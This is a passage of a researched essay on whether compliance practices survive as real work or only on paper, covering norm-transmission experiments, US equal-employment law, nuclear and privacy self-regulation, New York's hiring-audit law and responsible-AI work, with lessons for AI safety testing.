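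Both sides may be right about different people in the same company. The general counsel reads the penalty clause before every launch and knows that without it the company could cut the cost of testing. An evaluator may not have thought about the fine since her first week. If so, a penalty that the company never comes close to incurring would weaken the habit of testing less than a yearly dispute with the regulator over what counts as a test. This is a conjecture, but a study could check it by asking lawyers and evaluators why their company tests.

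Company pledges fit the model better than statutes do, because nobody orders a company to make one. But a pledge made to head off legislation is less voluntary than it looks, and the staff who carry it out may know that.

### Experiments with a light in a dark room

Case histories can't easily show whether a practice lasted because of its institutional character, since practices differ in so many other ways. Psychologists could avoid this problem by using the autokinetic effect. As Muzafer Sherif explained in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), a single fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move because nothing else is in view to locate it by. Since the light doesn't actually move, people who have to say how far it moved rely heavily on what others say. An experimenter can therefore introduce a convention among them and observe what happens to it.

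MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), did this with groups of four male high school students. Each member called out 30 estimates, then one left and a newcomer took his place. Groups left to themselves settled at a median of about 4.5 inches and stayed near it. In the other groups, three of the first four members were "plants" working for the experimenters. The plants gave estimates in a moderately arbitrary range of 9 to 15 inches in one condition, and a more extreme 15 to 21 inches in the other. The experimenters then removed the plants one at a time. The table starts with the first group that had no plants left.

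| Group after the plants had gone | Moderate norm: newcomer's estimates still in range | Moderate norm: group median | Extreme norm: newcomer's estimates still in range | Extreme norm: group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 93% | 11.2 in | 55% | 16.5 in |
| 2nd | 82% | 10.5 in | 23% | 12.5 in |
| 4th | 70% | 9.5 in | 5% | 7.7 in |
| 6th | 29% | 8.2 in | 0% | 6.5 in |
| 8th | 25% | 7.5 in | 0% | 6.0 in |

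Both norms weakened as members were replaced, and the more arbitrary one weakened much faster. But the moderate norm was still fairly strong in the fourth group. If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in that group had ever sat with a planted participant. The experimenters ran only two series of groups in each condition, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

The norm collapsed faster in an earlier experiment, in 1961, when Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had planted participants estimate a light's apparent movement at 15 to 16 inches. People judging alone said about 4. The norm decayed sharply in every condition, and adding more planted participants made little clear difference. MacNeil and Sherif attribute the decay both to the norm's distance from people's unprompted estimates and to its one-inch range, which left newcomers almost no room to vary. Jacobs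 and Campbell's explanation was that each newcomer judged a little lower than the people he learned from. A norm can disappear this way without anyone rejecting it, and a testing procedure could too if every new evaluator did it slightly less thoroughly than the colleague who trained her.

In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan ran an experiment that was closer to office work. Three players who were not allowed to talk each had to name a number so that the three numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the players one by one over 11 generations. By the fourth generation, groups had replaced the complicated procedures with easier ones. The easy procedures lasted to the end, although others were just as easy. So a practice needn't be the best available to survive turnover,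 but it helps a great deal if it is easy to carry out.

### What an office adds

None of these experiments varied whether participants thought of themselves as part of an organization. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, kept the same moving light and task but changed the social setting. In the first condition, the participant faced only the personal influence of another individual. In the second, the instructions described the session as work in an organization. In the third, the person whose estimates the participant heard also held a named office in that organization.

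She tested persistence by examining whether successive generations of participants passed the estimates on uniformly, whether people maintained them over time, and whether they resisted an attempt to change them. On all three tests, the estimates were more persistent in more institutional settings, which strongly supported her hypothesis.

This is the most direct evidence for the idea behind sedimentation. An estimate lasted better when it came from someone holding an office than when it came from just another person, even though the office had existed only since the experimenter described it. The result also suggests that assigning a practice to a post is a simple way to strengthen it. For example, a rule that the release evaluator signs the report should survive a resignation better than one employee's habit of checking it.

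Participants may instead have supposed that people with an office knew more about the light, an explanation that Zucker's own review lists among the competing interpretations of such measures. Deferring to someone better informed is sensible and doesn't mean that anyone has taken anything for granted. If the person holding the office turned out to know nothing special, somebody who was deferring to knowledge would stop, while somebody who took the practice for granted might not notice that there was anything to reconsider.

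### How much of this applies to a company?

MacNeil and Sherif were wary of applying their results to real groups. Their participants wanted to do well and to feel less uncertain, but had no deeper stake in the answer. Where people do have such a stake, as in politics or religion, attitudes can persist for generations even after they become harmful. They also point out that real groups often don't adopt the "natural" answer. English spelling, for example, is highly arbitrary and inconveniences nearly everyone who learns it, yet it has survived many attempts at reform.

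The light was also an extreme case of ambiguity. When Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines, which they could see perfectly well, a unanimous group giving wrong answers influenced only about 37% of judgements. Testing an AI model involves both clear and ambiguous questions. A chemist can tell fairly easily whether the model gave a working answer to a chemistry problem. How many weeks of testing are enough, or what score makes a model safe to release, is much more ambiguous, so convention should have the most influence on questions of that kind.

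A product team gains time at every launch from a shorter test, whereas nobody in the dark-room experiments gained anything by saying 4 inches instead of 12, so the experiments probably understate how fast a demanding practice erodes in a company. But the students also had no written procedure, release form or colleague who would come back to complain, all of which slow erosion. We can therefore learn very little from the experiments' rates of decay about how many years a testing practice would last. Their comparisons are more likely to apply to companies, which means that burdensome procedures should decay faster than easy ones, and practices attached to a post should outlast those attached to a person.

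The pace of hiring may matter as much as either. In the groups of four high school students, one person was replaced at a time, so each newcomer joined three people who already knew the norm. MacNeil and Sherif recall that before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The old soldiers taught this to the first conscripts with some success. Then civilians arrived in large numbers, and within about a year of war only a few old-timers still spoke that way. A safety team that doubles in a year faces much the same problem.

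## How do professionals turn a legal duty into ordinary practice?

In 1960, employers in most of the United States could lawfully refuse to hire Black applicants, bar women from management and fire women when they married (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021). By the mid-1980s, many employers advertised vacancies, wrote job descriptions, used formal performance reviews and had grievance procedures. No statute required these practices. Personnel managers had adapted them from older ones to help their companies comply with laws against discrimination, and in time many personnel staff forgot that the practices were connected to those laws.

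When a legislature defines a problem but leaves the remedy open, an occupation can supply the remedy and become what Tolbert and Zucker call its champion. Employers who don't know how to comply accept this remedy, and it spreads through associations, training and people who change jobs. Eventually staff defend it for reasons that have little to do with the law. The history of American equal-employment law shows each of these steps.

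### A duty without instructions

In 1961, President Kennedy ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" to end discrimination, but the order did not define the term. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by private employers without defining "discrimination." According to *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (Dobbin, 2009), most managers never imagined that the Act applied to their own companies.

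The vague wording had little effect while sanctions were rare, but employers' legal risk grew quickly in the early 1970s. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that a hiring test could be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In 1972 Congress gave the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the power to sue employers itself. Discrimination suits rose from several hundred a year to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade. Meanwhile, judges kept changing their minds about whether employers could use hiring quotas or written tests, so employers risked large losses under rules that officials could not explain to them.

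In *The Strength of a Weak State*, Dobbin and Sutton (1998) contrasted this with France, where the state tended to specify the result it wanted, such as reserving 3% of jobs for disabled people. In his later book, Dobbin argued that French laws were no more precise, but that French courts reinterpreted statutes less freely. Employers there could safely assume the rules would stay the same, so they did little in response to them.

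On this later view, companies hire specialists because they expect the meaning of a duty to change, and even very detailed rules can lead them to do so. By 1984 the federal pension law of 1974 ran to 320 pages with its tax amendments, yet employers still needed accountants and tax lawyers to choose among its options and keep up with the changes.

### Why personnel managers got the work

Dobbin describes how personnel managers used civil rights law to introduce programmes they had long favoured, at a time when the decline of unions had left them with less negotiating to do. They told executives that formal procedures would keep the company out of court. Lawyers were the obvious people to advise on a new law, but unlike personnel managers, they didn't want to recommend remedies that the courts had not approved. Personnel managers could take charge with the chief executive's approval and didn't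 need a state licence.

The first proposals came from Lockheed's aircraft factory in Georgia, soon after the company won a billion-dollar air force contract. Personnel staff at large contractors borrowed job postings from union practice so that minority workers would hear about vacancies. They also added historically Black universities and women's colleges to their usual recruiting at Harvard and Yale. In the 1970s they introduced performance evaluations, salary grades and grievance procedures, reasoning that written rules left managers less room for bias. Dobbin suggests that accountants, had they led the response, would instead have set up systems to find unequal pay. What counted as compliance therefore depended heavily on which occupation offered a solution first.

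### How the remedies spread

Contractors exchanged ideas through a group called Plans for Progress, which soon had 300 members. In the 1970s, personnel associations and management journals took over promoting equal opportunity practices, and some managers became consultants. Barbara Boyle, who had designed IBM's first equal opportunity programme, opened a consultancy. She argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1973 that companies lost money by not having an affirmative action programme. By the end of the decade, one researcher counted 33 new practices in wide use. Employers kept adding more because nobody could say which ones were sufficient, and any of them might help persuade a judge that the company had made a good-faith effort.

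Many personnel managers learn their employers' rules and take them for the law. Dobbin has interviewed hundreds of these managers since the early 1980s, and they typically list many things they believe the law forbids, such as asking a woman applicant whether she is married or hiring someone without advertising the job. Company manuals prohibit these things, but statutes and court decisions rarely mention them. The managers were as likely to cite *The Drew Carey Show*, a television comedy whose hero works in personnel, as a Supreme Court ruling.

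### From compliance to good management

After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 on a promise to reduce regulation, his administration told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to bring fewer lawsuits and halved the staff of the office that oversaw contractors' affirmative action. Personnel managers kept their programmes but gave new reasons for them. In 1975, journals had recommended special offices as protection against the law, but by 1985 they were recommending them as a way to manage staff efficiently. "Affirmative action" became "diversity management", and consultants argued that a varied workforce gave a company a competitive advantage. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) attributes the programmes' survival to the specialists, who by then formed a group inside the company that supported them.

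These justifications began before Reagan took office, and some had substance. A 1974 article in a personnel journal argued that complying with the law gave employers better personnel systems. After the federal safety agency lowered the limit on cotton dust in 1978, one textile company automated production to comply, and its managers could document productivity gains.

Dobbin and Sutton surveyed 279 organizations in California, New Jersey and Virginia to find out when they had set up specialist offices between 1955 and 1985. They included two other laws that created duties without requiring new departments, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and the pension law. They used labour relations offices as a comparison because no major new law affected those offices in that period.

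| Office | New law | Adoption after the law | Adoption in 1981–85, with weaker enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1972 | Rose | Continued at about the same rate |
| Benefits | 1974 | Rose | Continued at about the same rate |
| Personnel | All three, from 1970 | Rose | Continued at about the same rate |
| Health and safety | 1970 | No clear rise | Rose |
| Labour relations | None | No general rise | No clear rise |

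The first equal opportunity offices in the sample appeared in 1968. By 1985, 40% of the employers had an equal opportunity office or officer. Health and safety offices fit the theory less well. Under the theory, they should have spread after the 1970 Act, but they clearly did so only after enforcement had weakened.

Dobbin and Sutton also found that an employer's characteristics, such as having a legal department, became much worse predictors of whether it would set up these offices. Before the new laws, 15 links between a characteristic and one of the four kinds of office were statistically significant. In 1981–85, only one was. Tolbert and Zucker predicted this pattern, but some links would have lost significance anyway, because the last period covers only five years and has fewer new offices to analyse.

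The survey recorded whether employers had these offices but not why, so the claim that new justifications kept the offices spreading rests on the timing and on what management journals printed. Employers may also have been responding partly to the legal pressure that remained after Reagan's cuts. Employees could still sue, and by Dobbin's account lawsuits under the Civil Rights Act were employers' main legal risk.

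### How an association persuades its own members

Personnel managers had to convince executives, but members of an occupation may also need to convince one another. *Theorizing Change* (Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings, 2002) traces such a debate among chartered accountants in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997, drawing on the reports, minutes and advertisements of the provincial and national institutes and on interviews with 25 people. Over those years, the institutes went from describing members mainly as auditors and tax specialists to describing them as all-round business advisers who might share a firm with lawyers and consultants. The largest firms wanted the change, and no law required it.

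In 1981 a committee proposed that accountants take on a wider advisory role, but its report "sank without a trace", in the chairman's words. Greenwood and colleagues think one likely reason is that the committee had not presented the matter as a problem. A 1986 report warned of "fundamental and pervasive change" facing the whole profession, but reassured small firms by treating management advice as an optional field outside the profession's core. Later reports said that accountants were qualified to give wider advice because of their profession's objectivity and high standards. By 1997, both accounting institutes had endorsed the new role.

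The accountants had commercial motives, but their institutes argued for the change almost entirely in terms of service and integrity. Similarly, an association that wanted its members to accept a safety duty would probably do better to present it as something careful practitioners already owe the public than to stress the fine for breaching it.

The profession's training changed far less than its official description. The Alberta institute ran six courses on management topics in 1990 and eight in 1997, and new members still had to pass examinations that emphasized accounting, particularly auditing. So an association's endorsement is weak evidence of what its newest members learn to do.

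### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators of American nuclear plants then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over one hundred interviews to describe how poor safety was before the accident and how INPO helped change it. The operators were "hostages" because an accident at one plant would threaten the future of all of them.

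INPO scores each plant and shows the scores to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose businesses he is endangering. Rees considers this a surprising success of self-regulation. Operators also learned to speak of safety as their own obligation. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* revisits an article written five years after the Three Mile Island accident, in which the head of the company that ran the plant wrote that a utility's responsibility for safety "is not diminished by regulation". He had good reason to say this publicly, regardless of how his staff behaved.

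It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from peer pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes peer pressure as INPO's main tool, but notes that INPO's inspections now also affect insurance premiums and that federal regulators remain an important check. *After Three Mile Island*, in The Nation, instead traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned to find faults in individual plants, and to the stricter enforcement that followed the accident. Interviews can show that executives felt ashamed of a low score, but they can't show that shame would have been enough without a regulator who could close the plant.

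Expertise does little for safety if experts have reason to keep quiet about what they know. Japan's nuclear industry had experts and formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the way Japan governed nuclear power encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

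### Privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied a newer occupation, the corporate privacy officer, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers, regulators and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. American and German companies had gone furthest in involving senior privacy officers in business decisions. French and Spanish officers spent more of their effort on legal formalities such as registering databases with the regulator.

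The American result resembles what happened with equal-employment law. The Federal Trade Commission policed privacy largely under a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and nobody could be sure in advance what it would object to. Privacy officers told their companies to ask what customers would expect. Product teams could ask this about a new design before any regulator had considered it. However, Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview officers known as leaders in the field, so their interviews are better evidence of what the job can become than of how it is usually done.

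*From Regulation to Engineering* (2026) reports that privacy law directly changes how developers work, and that a company's privacy climate strengthens this effect by shaping developers' professional attitudes. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of the technology workers interviewed either said that ethics work lacked a formal process or contrasted it with their companies' privacy and security checks. The contrast suggests that privacy checks had become a normal step in product development.

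### Surgical trainees

In 2003, the body that accredits medical training in the United States set a precise limit on trainee doctors' work of 80 hours a week on average. Katherine Kellogg's *Operating Room* (2009) compares how surgical departments at two hospitals responded, based on her 15 months of observation. Top managers at both supported the change, and both created night teams so that trainees could hand over their patients and go home.

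Many surgeons believed that a good surgeon stays with the patient, and they looked down on trainees who left. At one hospital, reformers of different ranks met regularly away from the defenders of the old system. They worked out how to do handovers, senior trainees backed the juniors who tried them, and the new practice took hold. Reformers at the other hospital had no such place to organize. The juniors there couldn't easily defy their superiors alone, and they went back to the old hours.

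The wording of the rule can't explain why the two hospitals had different results, though they may also have differed in ways that an observer would miss. The main obstacle to the rule was the profession's own idea of good work, and the rule succeeded only where some surgeons and trainees began to challenge that idea together.

### What the successful cases share

The law was vague in equal employment and American privacy, but the nuclear operators acted after an accident and the surgeons had to meet a numerical requirement, so a vague law is not essential. In every successful case, outsiders could seriously penalize the organizations through lawsuits, plant closures or the loss of accreditation. People inside the organizations also had the time and standing to work out what to do day to day, and they mostly used tools their colleagues already knew.

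Personnel and privacy officers also had counterparts at other companies, nuclear managers inspected each other's plants, and the surgical reformers had allies in other ranks. A manager can overrule an isolated specialist much more easily, and that specialist has nobody to ask whether other employers really do skip the procedure.

These similarities are suggestive, but most of the researchers chose cases that had already succeeded. Of these studies, only Kellogg's includes a closely matched failure. Nobody knows how many occupations proposed remedies that employers ignored, so we can't estimate from these cases how often the process works.

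### Professions have interests too

A sceptic could read the same history as an occupation enlarging itself. By the end of the twentieth century, the American personnel profession had grown tenfold while the workforce had only doubled. Dobbin and Sutton report that specialists exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to win money and staff. They also report that employers with a personnel department were less likely than others to create a separate benefits office, probably because personnel managers preferred to keep the work. The managing partner of an accounting firm in Alberta said that when the biggest firms choose a direction, the professional association "has to follow".

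A remedy can be useful even if its supporters benefit from it, and fewer people would have defended the programmes in the 1980s without that self-interest. The more serious criticism is that an occupation may replace the law's goal with whatever it knows how to provide. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws a similar warning from research on privacy work, where a written policy or a standard review can show that a company has a process without showing what the process achieves.

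The history of equal-employment compliance supports this charge. Dobbin wrote in 2009 that the remedies had spread among employers and won the approval of courts while remaining largely untested. Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, counts the apparent failure of diversity among the central findings of research on the subject. Federal contractors diversified their workforces faster than other employers in the 1970s but not in the 1980s, although equal opportunity offices were still spreading. Weaker enforcement also led some employers to cut their affirmative action programmes or raid their pension funds. The specialists had made their offices an ordinary part of American business, but the offices were not enough to sustain the gains the law was meant to produce.

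## When does compliance stay on paper?

A company can have an equal opportunity office with staff, a budget and a written policy while its managers hire the same people they would have hired without it. Sociologists call this gap between an organization's displayed policies and its actual work decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan popularized the idea in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), where they argued that such gaps are common and often help an organization survive.

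In their account, organizations adopt the departments, job titles and procedures that the society around them considers proper. This gives them legitimacy, which brings money and public support, whether or not the structures improve the work. But following every procedure strictly may get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. Organizations cope by separating their formal structure from the work itself. Managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and don't look too closely, and inspections become ceremonial. A hospital, for example, can report how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured.

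Compliance can stay on paper even when nobody is lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling depends on good faith, because everyone assumes that colleagues are doing their jobs properly. *Minimum Viable Ethics*, drawing on their article, adds that people inside a company may also believe it has changed if its departments work in isolation and nobody tracks outcomes. An AI developer could get into this position if its safety committee conscientiously reviewed every test report, but only after executives had fixed the launch date.

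### Can an ignored policy be institutionalized?

Tolbert and Zucker saw a contradiction in this theory. Meyer and Rowan describe institutionalized structures as ones that people take for granted as necessary, but people who think a procedure is necessary should act on it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that a structure is institutionalized only if it generates action, no matter how many organizations display it.

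A policy that everyone ignores stays on paper, but usually someone acts on part of it. If a compliance officer reports every quarter on a test that nobody takes seriously, the reporting is a real routine and may be thoroughly institutionalized even though the test isn't. An observer should therefore check separately whether the reporting and the testing would continue if the requirement were withdrawn.

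In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two related problems: failing to carry out a policy, and faithfully carrying out a policy that has little connection to its goal. They expected the second to become more common as outside monitoring made policies harder to ignore. Tolbert and Zucker's objection doesn't apply to the second problem, since people do the work. For example, evaluators may diligently run an outdated test before every launch.

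### How courts come to accept the paperwork

The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman explained how such structures can change the law itself. She called this legal endogeneity because the law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it regulates. Her fullest account is *Working Law* (2016), a book about American civil rights law in the workplace.

The process starts with an ambiguous law, such as the Civil Rights Act. Employers respond with policies, grievance procedures and special offices that show attention to the law. Edelman called these "symbolic structures". They signal compliance, but they can also achieve something.

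Managers then reinterpret the law as they run these structures. In 1993, Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande reported on interviews with people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies. These handlers tended to treat complaints as ordinary management problems, such as personality clashes. An employee might get a transfer, but nobody would decide whether the employer had broken the law.

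Finally, employers' lawyers cite the structures in court as evidence of fair treatment. Judges who see the same procedures at every respectable employer come to see them as normal practice for a law-abiding employer. Once a court accepts this evidence, other employers have a legal reason to adopt the structures.

In 1986, the Supreme Court refused to automatically protect employers from sexual harassment claims merely for having a policy and a grievance procedure. In 1998, it gave employers a defence in some cases of harassment by supervisors if they could show that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. An unused policy shouldn't meet that standard, but whether it does depends on how closely a judge examines it.

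Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues measured how closely judges looked in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They coded 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, distinguishing three ways a judge might use an employer's structures:

| Level | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Reference | Mentions the structure |
| Relevance | Treats it as bearing on whether the employer discriminated |
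| Deference | Infers from its presence that the employer treated people fairly, without examining whether it worked |

The structures' influence on judges grew over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required a ruling on something judges couldn't observe directly, such as an employer's motives. We can't tell from the study how many deferential rulings were wrong, since some of the procedures may have worked well. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes that settled, so part of the trend could reflect a change in which cases reached a decision.

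The finding about unobservable facts is worrying for AI because a judge can't see whether a model is safe any more than she can see a motive. A developer's testing procedure is much easier to examine, so she might be tempted to ask only whether the developer had followed it.

### Is ambiguity the problem?

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that some uncertainty in AI rules is necessary. The European Union's AI Act sets abstract duties, which standards bodies, regulators and companies have to translate into technical tests. Nobody knows enough to specify all the tests in advance, so the people involved need room to experiment and negotiate what the duties mean. They think fixing the details too early would cut that learning short.

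Their argument depends on regulators getting good evidence back from companies. The Act provides for this partly through regulatory sandboxes, where developers can experiment under supervision. Edelman's history shows the risk when that evidence is mainly about the companies' own procedures. The Act also partly formalizes the last step of the process she describes, because authorities presume that a company following an official harmonized standard complies with the law. This could work well if the standard requires a demanding test, but if it mainly requires documents, companies will have a legal right to be judged by those documents.

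### When a paper policy acquires force

Decoupling can also end. Tim Hallett called this "recoupling" in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), for which he observed an American urban elementary school. The school had officially accepted "accountability", the idea that outsiders should be able to check what teachers do and what pupils achieve, but teachers had continued to run their classrooms as they thought best. Then a new principal with a mandate to put accountability into practice began to monitor classroom work closely. Teachers who had been confident in their jobs no longer knew what counted as good work, and they organized against her.

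András Tilcsik described a more gradual change in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a formal, rule-based way of allocating its budget, but senior officials continued to allocate money by their own judgment. To appear to follow the new system, the agency needed staff who could operate it, and the people it hired believed in it. As they grew in number and influence, the agency began to use the system for its actual decisions.

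In both cases the policy began to affect practice when the personnel changed, without a new law at that point. The principal could impose the change from above, but met fierce resistance. The budget specialists had to wait until enough of them were in a position to decide. Each case covers a single organization, which researchers presumably studied because something had happened there. The cases therefore show that recoupling is possible, but not how often it occurs.

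Tilcsik's study gives some reason for hope about safety teams that companies set up mainly for show. A developer that wants credible test reports has to hire people able to write them, and those people may want to do more than write reports. But *Minimum Viable Ethics*, based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, found that such staff had no authority over products. They had often added their documents and tools to the release process, but without that authority, these practices remained largely separate from decisions about what to build. They could win an argument by appealing to regulation or product quality, but rarely on ethical grounds alone.

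### New York's law on hiring software

Sometimes companies don't even produce the required documents. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

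The audit calculates the share of people the software selects from each group, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. As a rule of thumb, American regulators consider a ratio below 0.8 worth investigating. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scores 0.5 complies by publishing the number, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

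Five months after enforcement began, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported on a check of 391 employers by 155 student investigators. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two companies could use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Other employers may not have used such software, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have hidden an embarrassing result. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can count those who comply but can't tell who is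 violating the law.

Employers also had good reason not to publish their audits. The theoretical maximum fine was $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed bias could help someone bring a discrimination case that cost much more. Nearly every published audit reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them. By early November 2024, Metaxa and co-authors (2025) had found only 116 public audits, and had great difficulty locating them and extracting the data.

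The city did little to find violators. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to the website AI Audits USA. The city agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The student investigators had faced much the same obstacle.

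Enforcement may become more serious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner, plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The agency has warned employers about algorithms that harm workers. However, its record settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, so it is weak evidence of how the agency will treat hiring software. The mayor has proposed a law that would let individuals and nonprofits sue over unfair or unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If the law covered hiring software, employers would face a threat closer to the one that made them turn to personnel managers in the 1970s.

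Both laws were ambiguous, but employers responded to them in opposite ways. In the 1970s, employers knew that the Civil Rights Act covered them but not what would satisfy a court, so they kept adding procedures. In New York, employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, and the procedure itself exposed them to lawsuits. Companies that don't know how to comply seem to make at least a visible effort when penalties are high, but doubt about who is covered seems to give them an excuse to do nothing. The two laws also differed in age, scope and enforcement, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

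### Responsible-AI work in industry

The evidence from inside technology companies is more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, so it is much broader than testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Much of the research concerns fairness.

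Studies from before 2023 often described a gap between a company's published principles and what its technical teams did. Developers tested for fairness after a public scandal, or because one colleague pressed for it. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. Some developers now test for fairness habitually, especially where their employers help them learn the tools. Some companies count good documentation towards performance reviews.

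These changes resemble the early steps of institutionalization, but they don't show that the work affects products. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other development work. A similar number found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do it well. The review cites a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used selected results to claim that a model was fair. A manager who saw only that someone had done the fairness check couldn't know this.

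Legal pressure didn't reliably get companies to do more than comply on paper. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy or discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. Practitioners elsewhere worried that documentation would become something people did only to comply.

The methods of these studies limit what they can show about decoupling. About two-thirds used interviews, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning what practitioners believe and complain about, but practitioners may be wrong when they sincerely believe a checklist matters. The apparent progress may also partly reflect differences in whom researchers recruited. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing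 the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this doesn't establish that their products changed.

Outsiders who score frontier developers' safety frameworks have even less to go on, since they mostly grade documents.

### Why paper compliance can last

Paper compliance may last longer than real compliance, partly because it is easier. Easy procedures survived turnover best in Weick and Gilfillan's experiment. Filling in a form is much easier than delaying a launch, so a company under pressure will probably keep the form and shorten the test.

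Compliance on paper also meets little opposition. Product teams have no reason to campaign against a test whose result they can ignore. Executives can show the report to regulators and customers, and specialists and outside auditors earn their living from the work. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that established audit firms could standardize audits of online platforms and weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Firms could then be paid for audits that are finished on time but reveal little about the platforms.

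Ineffective procedures are also hard to notice. An empty test is less of a visible burden than a demanding one that delays products, and if nobody measures whether it works, nobody has evidence against it. If courts accept the procedure as proof of compliance, a developer that drops it gives up a legal defence. Meanwhile, people who might have pressed for something better may think the problem has been dealt with.

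Only some paper compliance would pass the withdrawal test. If New York repealed its audit law, most employers would have little reason to keep publishing audits. But safety reports could outlast the rule requiring them if investors, insurers and large customers came to expect them, much as equal opportunity offices outlasted strict enforcement. This could happen even if the reports had never led a developer to change a launch.

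An observer could check whether a test matters by looking for launches that it delayed or changed. Finding none would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the models may have passed. A more direct check would be to put a model with a known dangerous capability through the company's ordinary release process, without telling the people who run it, and see whether anyone stops the launch.

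## Does a practice survive when the requirement behind it is withdrawn?

The withdrawal test has been a thought experiment so far, but sometimes a government or company does end a requirement or stop paying for a practice, and researchers can compare what people did before and after. They call such an event a natural experiment because nobody arranged it for research. The best-studied cases come from medicine and hiring, and at first they seem to conflict. British family doctors quickly cut back several kinds of care when the payments for that care ended, but American employers kept increasing the Black share of their workforce after an affirmative action rule stopped applying to them.

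### British doctors lose their bonuses

In 2004 the National Health Service began to pay family doctors' practices for meeting a long list of targets, such as controlling the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, originally supplied 20–25% of a practice's income. The targets were weaker than a legal duty because a practice could choose to ignore them, but doing so meant a painful loss of income.

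In 2014 the scheme stopped paying for many of the targets. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 of them in the electronic records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. They compared these with six targets that the scheme still paid for. Performance on all 12 fell in the first year, while performance on the six paid targets barely changed. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell the most, by 62.3 percentage points.

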